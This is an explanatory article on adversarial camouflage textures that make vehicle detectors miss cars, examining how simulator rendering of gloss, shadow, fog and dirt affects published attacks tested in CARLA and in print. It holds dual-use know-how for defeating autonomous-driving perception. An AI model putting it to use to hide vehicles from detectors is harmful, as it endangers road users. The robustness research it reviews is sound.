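# Reflectance, lighting and weathering of adversarial textures in driving simulators

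## How a simulated surface gets its colour and what is left out

An adversarial texture is a surface pattern computed to make a computer-vision model fail. Most research on these textures in driving concerns object detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and signs in a camera image. Researchers call a flat adversarial texture that covers part of an object or sign a patch, and one that covers most or all of a vehicle's body a camouflage. A successful camouflage makes the detector miss a car that a human driver can plainly see, or report it with too little confidence to count as a detection.

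Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* that trials on real roads are expensive and sometimes impossible. Researchers therefore usually test in simulation, and many use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. These tests are meant to predict how printed vinyl would perform on a real car, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on how closely the simulated surface reflects light as the real one would. Gloss, dirt, faded ink, a tree's shadow and a film of water all change the light that reaches the camera, but only experiments can show whether they also change the detector's output.

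### Scoring an attack

The most common score is AP@0.5, a detector's average precision at 50% overlap. A detector returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Boxes are added one at a time, from most to least confident, to plot precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under that curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

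Attack success rate, the share of images or frames in which the attack achieves its aim, is simpler but easier to misread, because papers use different denominators. Wu and colleagues, for instance, report P0.5, which looks like AP@0.5 but is the share of images in which the detector finds the car at a confidence threshold of 0.5. A plain black car scored 0.91 and their best camouflage 0.39. That is a 61% success rate over all images, but a 57% drop relative to the plain car's score.

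The same experiment shows why a baseline of random patterns matters. Random coloured blocks of the same size alone lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.57, so the search for an adversarial pattern accounts for only about a third of the total fall. When the team stretched small random patterns over the car by interpolation, which blurs the edges between colours, the score fell only to 0.88. Much of the effect therefore came from crisp, high-contrast blocks, and gloss, dust and shadow all affect contrast.

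A pattern that works from one camera position may fail from the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Wu and colleagues credit to Athalye and co-authors: one optimises the texture for its average effect over many sampled views and conditions. In symbols,

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\, \ell\big(D(R(T,c))\big) \right]$$

where $T$ is the texture, $c$ a condition drawn from a set $C$, $R$ the renderer that turns texture and condition into an image, $D$ the detector, and $\ell$ a loss that falls as the detector loses the object. In practice one draws a batch of conditions, renders the object under each, averages the losses and adjusts the texture. The average covers only what $C$ contains and what $R$ can draw. Wu and colleagues searched over 16 camera positions, at 5 and 8 metres, and tested on 96, at distances up to 15 metres. They varied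 distance and viewing angle only. A thousand more viewing angles would not have prepared the pattern for a low sun, and no amount of sampling brings in gloss if the renderer has no term for it.

### The rendering equation

Physically based rendering, which computes reflected light from material parameters and light sources, starts from an equation that James Kajiya published in 1986:

$$L_o(x,\omega_o) = L_e(x,\omega_o) + \int_{\Omega} f_r(x,\omega_i,\omega_o)\, L_i(x,\omega_i)\,(n\cdot\omega_i)\, d\omega_i$$

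The left side is the light leaving point $x$ on the surface in direction $\omega_o$, towards the camera. $L_e$ is light the surface itself emits, which is zero for ordinary paint. The integral adds up contributions from every direction $\omega_i$ in the hemisphere above the surface, and each contribution has three factors. $L_i$ is the light arriving from that direction, such as from the sun, the sky or a neighbouring wall. The factor $n\cdot\omega_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal $n$, the direction in which the surface faces. Light arriving at a slant spreads over more area and so illuminates each point less. The remaining factor, $f_r$, is the bidirectional reflectance distribution function, or BRDF. It gives how much light from each incoming direction leaves in each outgoing direction, and so contains all the material differences that make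 vinyl look different from chrome or wet asphalt.

In diffuse reflection the surface scatters light equally in all directions and looks the same from every angle. The BRDF is then a constant, $\rho/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the albedo: the share of light that the surface scatters diffusely, per colour channel, independent of the lighting. Specular reflection leaves near the mirror direction, and the eye sees it as gloss, highlights and glare. Game engines commonly add the two:

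$$f_r = (1-m)\,\frac{\rho}{\pi} + \frac{D\,F\,G}{4\,(n\cdot\omega_i)(n\cdot\omega_o)}$$

The second term treats the surface as a field of microscopic mirrors. $D$ describes how many of them are tilted to reflect light from $\omega_i$ to $\omega_o$. The roughness parameter controls $D$, and raising it spreads the reflection from a small, bright highlight into a faint sheen. $G$ accounts for mirrors that block one another, and $F$, the Fresnel factor, makes the reflection stronger at grazing angles. The metallic value $m$ runs from 0 for paint, plastic and vinyl to 1 for bare metal, which has no diffuse part and tints its reflections with its own colour.

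Diffuse light multiplies the pattern of an adversarial texture, whereas the reflection from a non-metallic surface adds to it. If two neighbouring blocks have albedos of 0.8 and 0.1, the first is eight times as bright as the second under any uniform diffuse lighting. If a glossy coat also reflects a patch of sky worth 0.3 on the same scale, the values become 1.1 and 0.4, a ratio of less than three to one. The pattern is still there but has lost much of its contrast, and the affected area moves across the car as the camera moves.

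Shadows reduce $L_i$. A shadow over the whole pattern darkens both blocks by the same factor, so their ratio stays at eight to one. If a shadow edge runs between them and the bright block receives only a tenth of the light, it drops to 0.08 and becomes darker than the sunlit dark block.

### From the optimiser to the printed sheet

A typical vehicle camouflage passes through four stages, and each has its own version of the equation above.

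Game engines do not supply gradients, the derivatives that would show how to change each texture pixel to weaken the detector. Researchers therefore optimise textures with a differentiable renderer, which lets gradients pass from the detector's output back to the texture. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 28 works in this area, 24 of them attacks. The textures are usually stored in a UV map, a flat image whose pixels correspond to points on the 3D model. Many of the works add penalties to the detector loss. Total variation penalises abrupt differences between adjacent pixels, and another term penalises colours that are far from a list of printable ones.

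In the simplest case, the renderer computes only the diffuse term, so a texture pixel's colour is its albedo times the light falling on it. Because this leaves out highlights, the optimised texture may rely on contrasts that a glossy surface would wash out. Lighting also gets little attention. Of the works that Hull and colleagues survey, fifteen manipulate texture and only two manipulate illumination. They attribute this gap to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene.

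Compositing comes next, within the same loop. The renderer draws the car alone, and the researcher pastes it into a photograph or a simulator frame:

$$I = M \odot R(T,c) + (1-M)\odot B$$

Here $B$ is the background, $M$ is a mask equal to 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Nothing in $B$ affects the car, so a building in the background casts no shadow on the bonnet and a red lorry alongside leaves no reflection in the door. Some methods try to recover some of these effects. Hull and colleagues describe RAUCA, a camouflage method from 2024 that trains an encoder-decoder network to extract the environmental conditions and apply them to the rendered car.

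In the third stage, the finished texture goes onto a vehicle in a full simulator. Hull and colleagues attribute the switch to the lack of simulation features in differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D. Unreal Engine and CARLA supply varied scenes, lighting and traffic. In the simulator, the sun casts shadows and the car's paint has its own gloss, so the texture may be rendered on a specular surface for the first time after optimisation has ended.

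The last step is printing the texture. The printer, ink and vinyl determine the gamut, which is the set of colours they can reproduce, and the manufacturer determines the sheet's finish. Covering a whole car is costly, so some teams print only a sticker for a door or another small area. A test with the printed texture leaves nothing out, but the experimenter no longer controls the light and can seldom repeat the test many times.

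Unreal Engine's standard materials have roughness and metallic values and produce highlights. Differentiable renderers can include reflections too, since Mitsuba is both differentiable and physically based. When reflections are left out, the cause is more often the shading model chosen for the optimisation, or the material values that an experimenter gives the car afterwards, than a limit of the software. Wu and colleagues used no differentiable renderer. They put each candidate pattern on a car in CARLA, took pictures, ran the detector and kept the patterns with the lowest scores, mutating them from round to round. Every measurement therefore included the effect of CARLA's car paint on the light. Such a search has no gradients to guide it, and they made it feasible by repeating one small pattern across the body. They had also tried an earlier approach that trains a "clone" network to imitate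 the simulator and detector together and takes gradients from the clone, but their clone imitated the pair well only within a small range of colours.

A newer approach avoids the 3D model. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, object that optimising a UV texture requires exact geometry, camera parameters and lighting, which are typically available only in simulation. They instead fine-tune an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs, and report that a detector's average precision at 50% overlap falls by more than 38%. To keep the vehicle's shape, they penalise differences in lightness between the original and repainted car. Lightness in a photograph mixes albedo with illumination, so the penalty tends to preserve the original highlights and shadows, whatever finish the new paint would have.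 Using photographs clearly improves on a composite because the light is real, but the edited picture is still a guess about how the paint would look in that light.

### What CARLA lets an experimenter set

CARLA's programming interface can replace the textures of an object while the simulation runs. CARLA's *MaterialParameter.h* defines four slots:

- a diffuse map, which holds the base colour;
- a normal map, which tilts the surface at fine scale to suggest bumps;
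- a combined map for ambient occlusion (the darkening of crevices), roughness, metallic value and emission;
- an emissive map, for surfaces that give off light.

Users can therefore set roughness and metallic value for each pixel. Few newcomers will start there, because the official example, CARLA's *Change textures through the API*, loads one edited colour image and applies it to the diffuse slot of an apartment building. This changes the albedo but not the other maps, so the new pattern keeps the gloss of the old surface. That hardly matters on a building, but on an object with a polished finish, a matt vinyl wrap would look as shiny as lacquer.

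The interface is also limited to static meshes, Unreal's term for rigid geometry without a skeleton. In CARLA's published source code for Unreal Engine 5, the function loops over an object's static meshes and writes the texture into every material it finds there. Any part of a vehicle built as a skeletal mesh is left unchanged. The four slots also match the four textures that CARLA's *Material customization* describes for buildings. Car bodies have a more complex material, documented on the same page for the older Unreal Engine 4 version. It includes a clear coat with adjustable opacity and glossiness, metallic flakes, and a noise setting that imitates the "orange peel" dimples of sprayed paint. It also includes dust that settles on upward-facing surfaces and dulls the metallic reflections, and mud that covers the body from the sills up to a chosen height. To change any of this, a user has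 to build CARLA from source and open the Unreal editor. CARLA's guide to preparing new vehicles, *Content authoring*, lists the clear coat among the most important parameters for imitating real car paint.

Dirt has been available on CARLA's cars for years, but using it requires a step outside the Python interface. Unreal Engine's *Top tips on using Substrate materials for automotive visualization* presents a further option, a system that stacks layers with different properties, such as a clear coat over paint or water over another surface. Such a feature affects an experiment only if somebody has built the car's material with it.

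CARLA's weather settings apply to the whole scene. The weather structure in its Unreal Engine 5 code has 14 numerical fields. Two set the sun's altitude and azimuth. Cloudiness, three fog settings and three scattering settings affect the light before it reaches the car, and the other five are precipitation, precipitation deposits, wetness, wind and dust storm. The defaults describe a dry, cloudless day with the sun 75 degrees above the horizon, although individual maps can load their own values. These defaults favour an adversarial texture because the light is strong and comes from high up, with few long shadows. No field adds dirt to a particular car or ages its paint.

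The conversion from sun angle to brightness is a modelling choice, which CARLA's developers have revised. For flat ground, the cosine factor in the rendering equation equals the sine of the sun's elevation. According to a comment in CARLA's *Weather.cpp*, dated 2026, the renderer already applies that factor, so dimming the sun by the sine counted it twice and left only 0.3% of midday brightness with the sun at 3 degrees. (The sine of 3 degrees is 0.052, and its square is 0.0027.) The code now raises the extra dimming to the power 0.01, so that this dimming alone leaves about 97% of the sunlight at that height. The change matters more for upright surfaces than for the road, because a low sun strikes a sign or a car door almost head-on.

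The same file corrects the saved sky settings, which had scaled indirect light by factors far from the physical value of 1, including 0.3 for the sun and 5 for the sky. These factors flattened shadows and made the light differ from map to map. The code now sets both to 1. It also adds bloom, the glow that spreads around very bright pixels, to the view on the user's screen. Each simulated colour camera has its own bloom setting, so an experimenter who wants glare has to check the camera rather than the screen.

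CARLA's versions differ enough that a result should be reported with its version number. The simulator ran on Unreal Engine 4 for years, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced an update still based on version 4.26. The update added Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that restyles the simulator's output from a text prompt, for instance with different weather or lighting. The restyled frames look more varied, but the changes come from a generative model and do not correspond to any material parameter. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced the move to Unreal Engine 5.5, along with remodelled vehicles. CARLA's current documentation offers version 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8.

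The new engine's main novelty for surface appearance is Lumen, its system for indirect light and reflections. Much of the light on a real object has first bounced off other surfaces, which affect its colour and intensity (CARLA, 2024). Lumen models this light, which gives a better estimate of $L_i$ in the rendering equation. A simulated car can therefore match the lighting of its surroundings more closely than a composite can. Lumen does not change $f_r$, which is still determined by whoever sets the material.

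### Where each effect drops out

The table applies the equation and CARLA's documented settings to the usual pipeline: a diffuse renderer, a composite, a colour map sent to CARLA, and a print. It shows where the pipeline omits effects by default. Some teams have restored some of these effects, and a missing effect may make little difference to the detector.

| Effect | What it changes physically | Where the usual pipeline loses it | What CARLA offers |
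|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | Specular part of the BRDF | Optimisation, if the renderer is diffuse; later, if the pattern keeps the old surface's roughness | Roughness and metallic maps; clear coat on car bodies, in a source build |
| Glare | Very strong light at the lens, from a highlight or from the sun itself | Optimisation and compositing, which have no lens model | Sun position; bloom setting on each camera |
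| Gamut | Range of albedos that ink can reach | Between optimisation and print, unless a printability penalty narrows the gap | No printer limit; the diffuse map takes any colour value |
| Dirt | Albedo and roughness, unevenly over the surface | Optimisation; then CARLA, if the user leaves the car material alone | Dust and mud on car bodies, in a source build |
| Fading | Albedo, over months or years and differently for each ink | Every stage before outdoor use, including a test on a fresh print | No ageing control; the user must supply a faded colour map |
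| Cast shadow | Incoming light, with sharp edges across the pattern | Compositing, because the background cannot shade the car | Shadows that follow the sun's position |
| Wetness | Albedo and BRDF, through a film of water | Optimisation and compositing | Scene-wide wetness and precipitation fields |

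## Camouflages designed without reflections and tested on glossy cars

In the usual pipeline, gloss first appears after the pattern has been optimised. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, measured how much effectiveness a camouflage loses at that point. For textures from three earlier methods and one of their own, they ran the same detector on images from the renderer that had produced each texture, then on images of the textured car in Unreal Engine 4.

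### One texture, two renderers

Two of the earlier methods, Dual Attention Suppression (DAS, 2021) and the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA, 2022), use the Neural Mesh Renderer, an early differentiable renderer that cannot draw reflections, and paste its output onto a CARLA background. DAS covers only part of the car's body. The Differentiable Transformation Attack (DTA, 2022) and ACTIVE instead use neural networks trained on CARLA images to predict how a car's appearance changes with its colour.

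All four textures targeted YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, and the car was an Audi e-tron. According to the supplementary material of *ACTIVE*, the DAS and FCA textures came from those methods' official code, and Unreal ran at its "epic" quality setting. Scores here and in the rest of the section are AP@0.5 in per cent.

| Texture | Renderer used in its design | Score in that renderer | Score in Unreal Engine 4 |
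|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | none | not reported | 99.57 |
| DAS | Neural Mesh Renderer | 88.55 | 96.09 |
| FCA | Neural Mesh Renderer | 52.05 | 92.28 |
| DTA | Learned network, simple projection | 16.91 | 41.95 |
| ACTIVE | Learned network, improved projection | 1.28 | 7.29 |

Assuming the plain car would also have scored close to 100 in the original renderers, FCA cut the score by almost half in its own renderer but by only 7 points in Unreal. DAS had little effect in either. Suryanto and colleagues observed that reflections mostly obscured the DAS and FCA textures, and suggest the car's metallic material may have caused those reflections.

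Camouflages made with learned renderers lost less effectiveness, and the renderers' design may explain why. ACTIVE's network takes an image of a grey car in a scene and produces two maps. One is multiplied by the new texture, as diffuse light would be, and the other is added to it, as a reflection would be. The team trained the network on 50,625 CARLA images of five cars in nine flat colours, so it could learn any highlights that CARLA's paint produced. The optimiser then had to find a pattern that worked despite those highlights.

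A comparison in Unreal with more camera positions and four detectors included a random pattern as a baseline. Against YOLOv3, the plain car scored 90.67, FCA 76.92 and the random pattern 70.01. FCA was optimised against YOLOv3, yet it lowered the score less than the random pattern did. Gloss alone does not easily explain this, because the random pattern was on the same car in the same engine, presumably with the same finish, and should also have lost contrast. Either FCA's pattern is unusually sensitive to reflections or something else damaged it when it was transferred to Unreal.

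### Reflections or misplaced texture

The most likely other cause is texture mapping. DAS and FCA optimise the colours of the 3D model's triangular facets rather than a flat image, and these colours must be converted into a UV map before a game engine can use them. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* that this conversion stretches and reshapes the texture after optimisation, which weakens the attack. Their paper presents a newer version of RAUCA, the camouflage method that uses a network to extract environmental conditions from an image.

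DTA's network can represent reflections, but it projects the pattern onto curved bodywork too simply, and Suryanto and colleagues attribute its weaker result to inaccurate mapping. DTA lost 25 points when transferred to Unreal, which suggests how much a mapping error can reduce performance. FCA lost 40, but its finish changed and its texture was converted at the same time, so the whole drop can't be attributed to reflections.

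An experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of lighting from that of mapping. They optimised textures with three renderers and tested all of them in CARLA. The average score over six detectors was 20.1 with the plain Neural Mesh Renderer and fell to 9.1 when they added a network that supplies the scene's lighting and weather. Optimising the UV map directly, which removes the conversion step, brought it to 8.2. Lighting and weather therefore mattered far more than mapping in this set-up. But the added network conveys shadow, fog and darkness as well as reflections, and the test car had an unusually dull surface, so gloss probably accounts for little of the gain.

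### How a reflection lowers contrast

In 1994, Christophe Schlick published a convenient approximation to the Fresnel factor, the share of light that a smooth surface mirrors:

$$F(\theta) = F_0 + (1-F_0)(1-\cos\theta)^5$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the line of sight and the surface normal, and $F_0$ is the reflectance when the camera faces the surface directly. Epic Games' guide *Physically Based Materials in Unreal Engine* gives $F_0$ as about 4% for the vast majority of materials. As $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees, the last factor approaches 1 and the surface reflects almost like a mirror.

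Suppose two neighbouring blocks of a pattern have albedos of 0.05 and 0.8, under a sky of uniform brightness 1. Without gloss, the blocks are as bright as their albedos, a ratio of 16 to 1. With a glossy coat, light that the coat mirrors never reaches the pigment, so a block with albedo $\rho$ has brightness

$$B = (1-F)\,\rho + F$$

| Viewing angle | Reflectance $F$ | Dark block | Bright block | Ratio |
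|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, no gloss | 0% | 0.050 | 0.800 | 16 |
| 0° (face-on) | 4% | 0.088 | 0.808 | 9.2 |
| 60° | 7% | 0.117 | 0.814 | 7.0 |
| 70° | 16% | 0.200 | 0.832 | 4.1 |
| 80° | 41% | 0.439 | 0.882 | 2.0 |

Almost all of the change is in the dark block, which fills up with reflected sky. A camouflage that depends on near-black shapes has more to lose than one built from mid-tones. (The plain sum of diffuse and specular terms that game engines commonly use, without the factor $1-F$, gives ratios of 9.3 face-on and 2.6 at 80 degrees.)

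Steep angles are common on the road. A camera 1.4 metres above the ground, 5 metres from a bonnet that is 0.9 metres high, views the bonnet at about 84 degrees from its normal. Doors appear face-on from directly beside the car but at a steep angle from behind in the next lane. In Suryanto and colleagues' wider comparison, the camera looked down by at most 45 degrees, so it always viewed a level roof at least 45 degrees from its normal.

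In a real environment, brightness varies with direction. A door may reflect dark tarmac and keep most of its contrast, while the sun's reflection can turn a small area completely white. Roughness affects such highlights but has little influence under a uniform sky, because the surface receives the same brightness from every direction.

The word "metallic" in Suryanto and colleagues' explanation could also refer to either of two mechanisms. Metallic car paint usually has a clear coat, which adds a white reflection as in the table. If the simulated material instead has a metallic value of 1, like bare metal, the pattern only tints the reflections. In the example above, the ratio would then stay at 16 face-on and fall to about 2 only at 80 degrees. The pattern would disappear mainly because shapes in the reflected street would obscure it.

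There is also incidental evidence that highlights can erase a contrast when the mapping stays fixed. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave the patterned parts of a rendered car one grey and the rest another, then looked for a threshold to separate them. Under strong light, highlights made parts of the body the same grey as the doors, and no threshold worked. They switched off all directional and point lights for this step to solve the problem. This illustrates the loss of contrast but does not measure its effect on detection, because a threshold is much cruder than a detector.

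### A sticker that reflects 0.8 per cent

Someone hiding a real car would probably use a printed wrap, whose finish may differ from car paint. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave their simulated vehicles what they call an approximate sticker material, with a metallic value of 0, a specular value of 0.1 and a roughness of 0.4.

Unreal Engine converts the specular value, which runs from 0 to 1, into a face-on reflectance from 0 to 0.08, according to Entagma's tutorial *Sloppy Unreal 03*. A post in the Epic forum thread *Changing the specular input for super accurat Materials* confirms that the scale is linear, and Epic's guide equates the default of 0.5 with roughly 4% reflection. A value of 0.1 therefore means 0.8%, a fifth of the default reflectance.

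A reflectance of 0.8% is very low for a plastic film. It corresponds to a refractive index of about 1.2, compared with 1.33 for water. Epic's list of measured specular values has plastic and glass at 0.5, water at 0.255 and ice at 0.224. Epic advises against lowering the specular value to make a surface look matt, because all materials have some specular reflection, and recommends high roughness instead. A matt laminate on vinyl works in much the same way as high roughness, scattering the reflection over a wide range of directions without making the plastic much less reflective. The low specular value favours the camouflage by raising its contrast. In the two-block example, the RAUCA sticker would have a face-on contrast of 13.9 to 1, compared with 9.2 to 1 for an ordinary plastic.

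Measuring a real wrap with a gloss meter would test the simulated value. The standard meter shines light at 60 degrees and compares the reflection with that of polished black glass, which counts as 100 units. That glass has a refractive index of 1.567 and reflects about 10% at this angle. By the full Fresnel equations, a perfectly smooth surface with a face-on reflectance of 0.8% would reflect about 3.3%, or 33 units, and roughness would lower the reading. A laminated vinyl that reads above 33 units is glossier than the simulated sticker could be at any roughness. Zhou and colleagues stuck printed camouflages on model cars but report no gloss readings for them.

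Their simulations include FCA on the duller surface, which allows a rough comparison with the ACTIVE test. In 16 weather settings absent from RAUCA's training images, YOLOv3 scored 59.1 on the plain car, 54.1 on a random pattern and 35.7 on FCA. FCA therefore clearly beat the random pattern, whereas in ACTIVE's test it had done worse. Gloss hiding the FCA texture in ACTIVE's test could explain the reversal, but the two tests also differ in weather, camera positions, random patterns and the detector's software version. The low score for the plain car shows that the weather alone made detection much harder.

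Zhou and colleagues also changed the material in their training images from something like car paint to the sticker. The average score of the resulting camouflage improved from 17 to 8.2. They changed the sun angles and camera positions at the same time, and the test car had the sticker finish in both cases, so the improvement may partly come from a closer match between training and test.

### Randomising the light and the material

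Designers who don't know how glossy the final surface will be can vary the finish during optimisation. Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*. Their method, Flexible Physical-camouflage Attack (FPA), uses a renderer built in PyTorch3D. For every training image, they draw a camera position, a type of light source, a light intensity between 0.2 and 5, and a material reflectivity between 0.5 and 1.5. A diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, produces the pattern.

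The renderer uses Phong shading, an older model that adds a highlight near the mirror direction of each lamp. It does not reflect the sky or the street, and its highlights do not strengthen at grazing angles as real Fresnel reflections do. It can therefore reproduce a shiny spot on a door, but not the gradual loss of contrast on a bonnet.

Li and colleagues then tested the finished camouflage at five light intensities, using 480 images at each. They counted an attack as successful if YOLOv5, a later detector in the same family, gave every box a confidence below 0.5.

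| Light intensity | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car, success rate (%) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| FPA camouflage, success rate (%) | 97.91 | 97.71 | 97.08 | 96.25 | 96.87 |

The camouflage's best and worst results differ by eight images out of 480. Li and colleagues varied the intensity of the light, although they present this as a test of robustness to different reflection coefficients. Their table labels the varied quantity "diffuse_color", which suggests that only the diffuse light changed. Stronger diffuse light leaves the pattern's contrast ratios unchanged until the brightest colours reach the maximum pixel value, so one would expect similar results whether or not the camouflage can withstand gloss. The test images also came from the renderer used in training, so the experiment doesn't include the change of renderer that made FCA much less effective.

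Another comparison in the same paper shows that a ranking can depend strongly on the rendering. Li and colleagues rendered FCA with its original neural renderer and applied ACTIVE with a repeated projection, which had worked poorly for DTA. YOLOv3 scored 26.5 on FCA and 49.7 on ACTIVE. Suryanto and colleagues' Unreal test gave the opposite order, with 76.92 for FCA and 19.52 for ACTIVE.

Li and colleagues also printed the camouflages on an HP colour printer, stuck them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and took 100 photographs of each. On SSD, another detector, FCA had scored 20.5 digitally and ACTIVE 24.7. In print they scored 71.3 and 57.1, so ACTIVE came out ahead, as it had in Unreal. FPA did best in print, although its YOLOv5 score rose from 8.8 on screen to 44.2. Printed colours, hand-cut pieces and the finish of the paper may all have contributed to that rise. A poor fit may also have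 raised FCA's score, since its published texture was made for an e-tron.

### Combining a differentiable renderer with CARLA

Liu and colleagues try to combine realistic images with gradients in their method, PAV-Camou, by rendering each view twice. CARLA draws the street and the car in its original paint. PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer, draws the same car with the adversarial texture, and the method uses a mask to paste only the patterned areas into CARLA's image. The windows, wheels, unpatterned bodywork and street therefore keep CARLA's realistic lighting. The pattern comes entirely from PyTorch3D, and any highlight that CARLA drew on a door disappears when the pattern replaces it. In the paper's equations, PyTorch3D renders the pattern in the same "dark light mode" that produces the mask, without directional or point lights. The method approximates the effect of reflections on the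 pattern only through random changes of brightness and contrast.

The printed camouflage nevertheless worked well. Liu and colleagues attached it to a 1:20 Chevrolet Impala on a turntable, filmed a full rotation and counted the frames in which each detector detected the car. Faster R-CNN, the detector they had attacked, detected the plain model in 81.8% of frames and the camouflaged one in 9.1%. YOLOv3's detection rate fell from 62.5% to 1.1%, but SSD's fell only from 84.1% to 70.5%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/88, so each is probably based on 88 frames. FCA also had some effect in print. YOLOv3 detected the car in 28.4% of frames with FCA, compared with 44.3% with a random pattern.

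Liu and colleagues also printed a camouflage that they had optimised without CARLA's images. It looked blurrier and hid the car less well than the version from the combined renderers. A print made without their correction for UV-map distortions was also weaker, even though the distortions were hard to see. The first comparison supports using realistic surroundings during optimisation, and the second supports careful mapping. Neither comparison varies the pattern's finish, which had no highlights during optimisation in any version. A direct test of gloss would change only the specular and roughness values and keep the texture, car, UV map, cameras and lighting the same. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran that test.

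## A camouflage trained for sun, fog and rain in CARLA

RAUCA, the method with the dull simulated sticker, is meant to keep working when the light and weather change. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) presented it in a machine-learning conference paper, *RAUCA*. Their extended paper, the one discussed so far, revised the renderer and the training images. In both papers, the training images vary the sun and fog, and rain appears only in the tests.

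### Adding weather to the bodywork

RAUCA improves its texture by repeating a loop:

1. CARLA supplies a picture of a plain car on a street, and a mask separates the car from the background.
2. The Neural Mesh Renderer draws the same car from the same camera position with the current texture. It applies its own simple light, so the drawing has the right shape and pattern but no weather.
3. An encoder-decoder network, the environment feature extractor, takes the picture of the plain car and outputs two maps of the light on its bodywork.
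4. As in ACTIVE, the program multiplies the drawing by one map and adds the other. It then pastes the result onto the CARLA background.
5. In the extended version, random changes of position, size, brightness and contrast follow.
6. The detector runs on the picture, and gradients pass back through all these steps to the texture.

The loss multiplies each predicted box's overlap with the true box by the detector's two confidence values and takes the largest product, so the optimiser targets the box closest to a correct detection. Another term keeps the texture smooth.

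In symbols, the fourth step gives the car's appearance as

$$X = E_1 \odot N(T) + E_2$$

where $N(T)$ is the drawing and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two maps. A shadow lowers $E_1$ and a highlight raises $E_2$. Fog does both. In the standard model of haze, a share $t = e^{-\beta d}$ of the car's light crosses a distance $d$ to the camera, where $\beta$ grows with the density of the fog, and the fog adds $(1-t)$ times its own brightness. Suppose $t$ is 0.3 and the fog's brightness is 0.6. Blocks of 0.8 and 0.1 then appear as 0.66 and 0.45, and a contrast of 8 to 1 shrinks to 1.5 to 1.

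The extractor needs its own training beforehand. Zhou and colleagues photographed the car in CARLA at four places, in 16 kinds of weather, from 128 viewpoints and in nine flat colours, for a total of 73,728 images. The network learned to predict from a picture of the white car how the other colours would look in the same spot. The training images included no patterned cars, but a pattern should pose no special difficulty because the two maps work pixel by pixel.

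### Sixteen combinations of sun and fog

The extended paper combines four sun altitudes (-90, 10, 45 and 90 degrees) with four fog densities (0, 25, 50 and 90 on CARLA's scale). The conference version used altitudes of -90, -30, 30 and 90 degrees, but CARLA is dark whenever the sun is below the horizon, so half of those altitudes produced night scenes. For the final texture, Zhou and colleagues used 32,768 images from 16 places.

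In the conference paper, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the weather images help, with and without the extractor. The scores are YOLOv3's AP@0.5, in per cent.

| Training images | Neural Mesh Renderer alone | With the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's default weather | 60 | 42 |
| 16 kinds of weather | 64 | 30 |

Varied weather lowered the score by 12 points with the extractor but raised it by 4 without it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the plain renderer cannot transfer the weather to the car, so the optimiser works from unrealistic images of a brightly lit car in a dark or foggy street. The 4-point rise could be chance, but there is no sign that foggy backgrounds help on their own.

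The extended paper repeats the comparison with the extractor in place. Averaged over six detectors, the score fell from 23.3 with default weather to 17.0 with the original 16 conditions. The paper prints one of the six scores for those 16 conditions as 0.901, but an average of 17.0 requires it to be 0.301. The further fall to 8.2, mentioned earlier, coincided with the change of finish, so it doesn't measure the effect of weather alone.

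### Unfamiliar weather and real light

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the camouflage transfers to unfamiliar weather, using the 16 CARLA presets absent from training. Nine have rain in their names, three are "wet", three are cloudy and one is a dust storm. The extended camouflage averaged 8.4 over the six detectors, almost the same as in familiar weather. ACTIVE scored 23.0 and the plain car 72.9.

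The paper pools all the presets, so it gives no separate score for the wet ones. On YOLOv3, the plain car's pooled score was 59.1 and the camouflaged car's was 1.2. If the three wet presets had cancelled the camouflage completely, the camouflaged car would have scored around 11, so whatever CARLA changes in those presets left at least some of the camouflage's effect.

Other features of a test can matter more than the weather. ACTIVE scored 59.4 on YOLOv3 in the conference paper's unseen weather, but the same published texture scored 17.6 in the extended paper. The plain car's score also fell, from 81.4 to 59.1. The extended test uses the duller sticker and includes views from almost directly overhead, where cars are hard to recognise. The conference test probably used a material like car paint, which would have given ACTIVE's pattern less contrast.

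Both papers also report tests with printed camouflages on 1:12 model cars. For the conference paper, the team took 432 photographs of each car at three times of day and another 120 in fog from a smoke machine. YOLOv3 scored as follows.

| Model car | Noon | Afternoon | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.0 | 82.0 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| FCA | 48.8 | 54.7 | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| DTA | 38.2 | 43.8 | 37.9 | 15.8 |
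| ACTIVE | 25.3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 16.3 |
| RAUCA | 25.2 | 19.1 | 13.7 | 20.0 |

RAUCA had its largest lead at night and none at noon. In fog, DTA and ACTIVE did better, although neither was trained for fog. Zhou and colleagues had trouble keeping the smoke at a constant density, so the fog results are weak evidence for any ranking.

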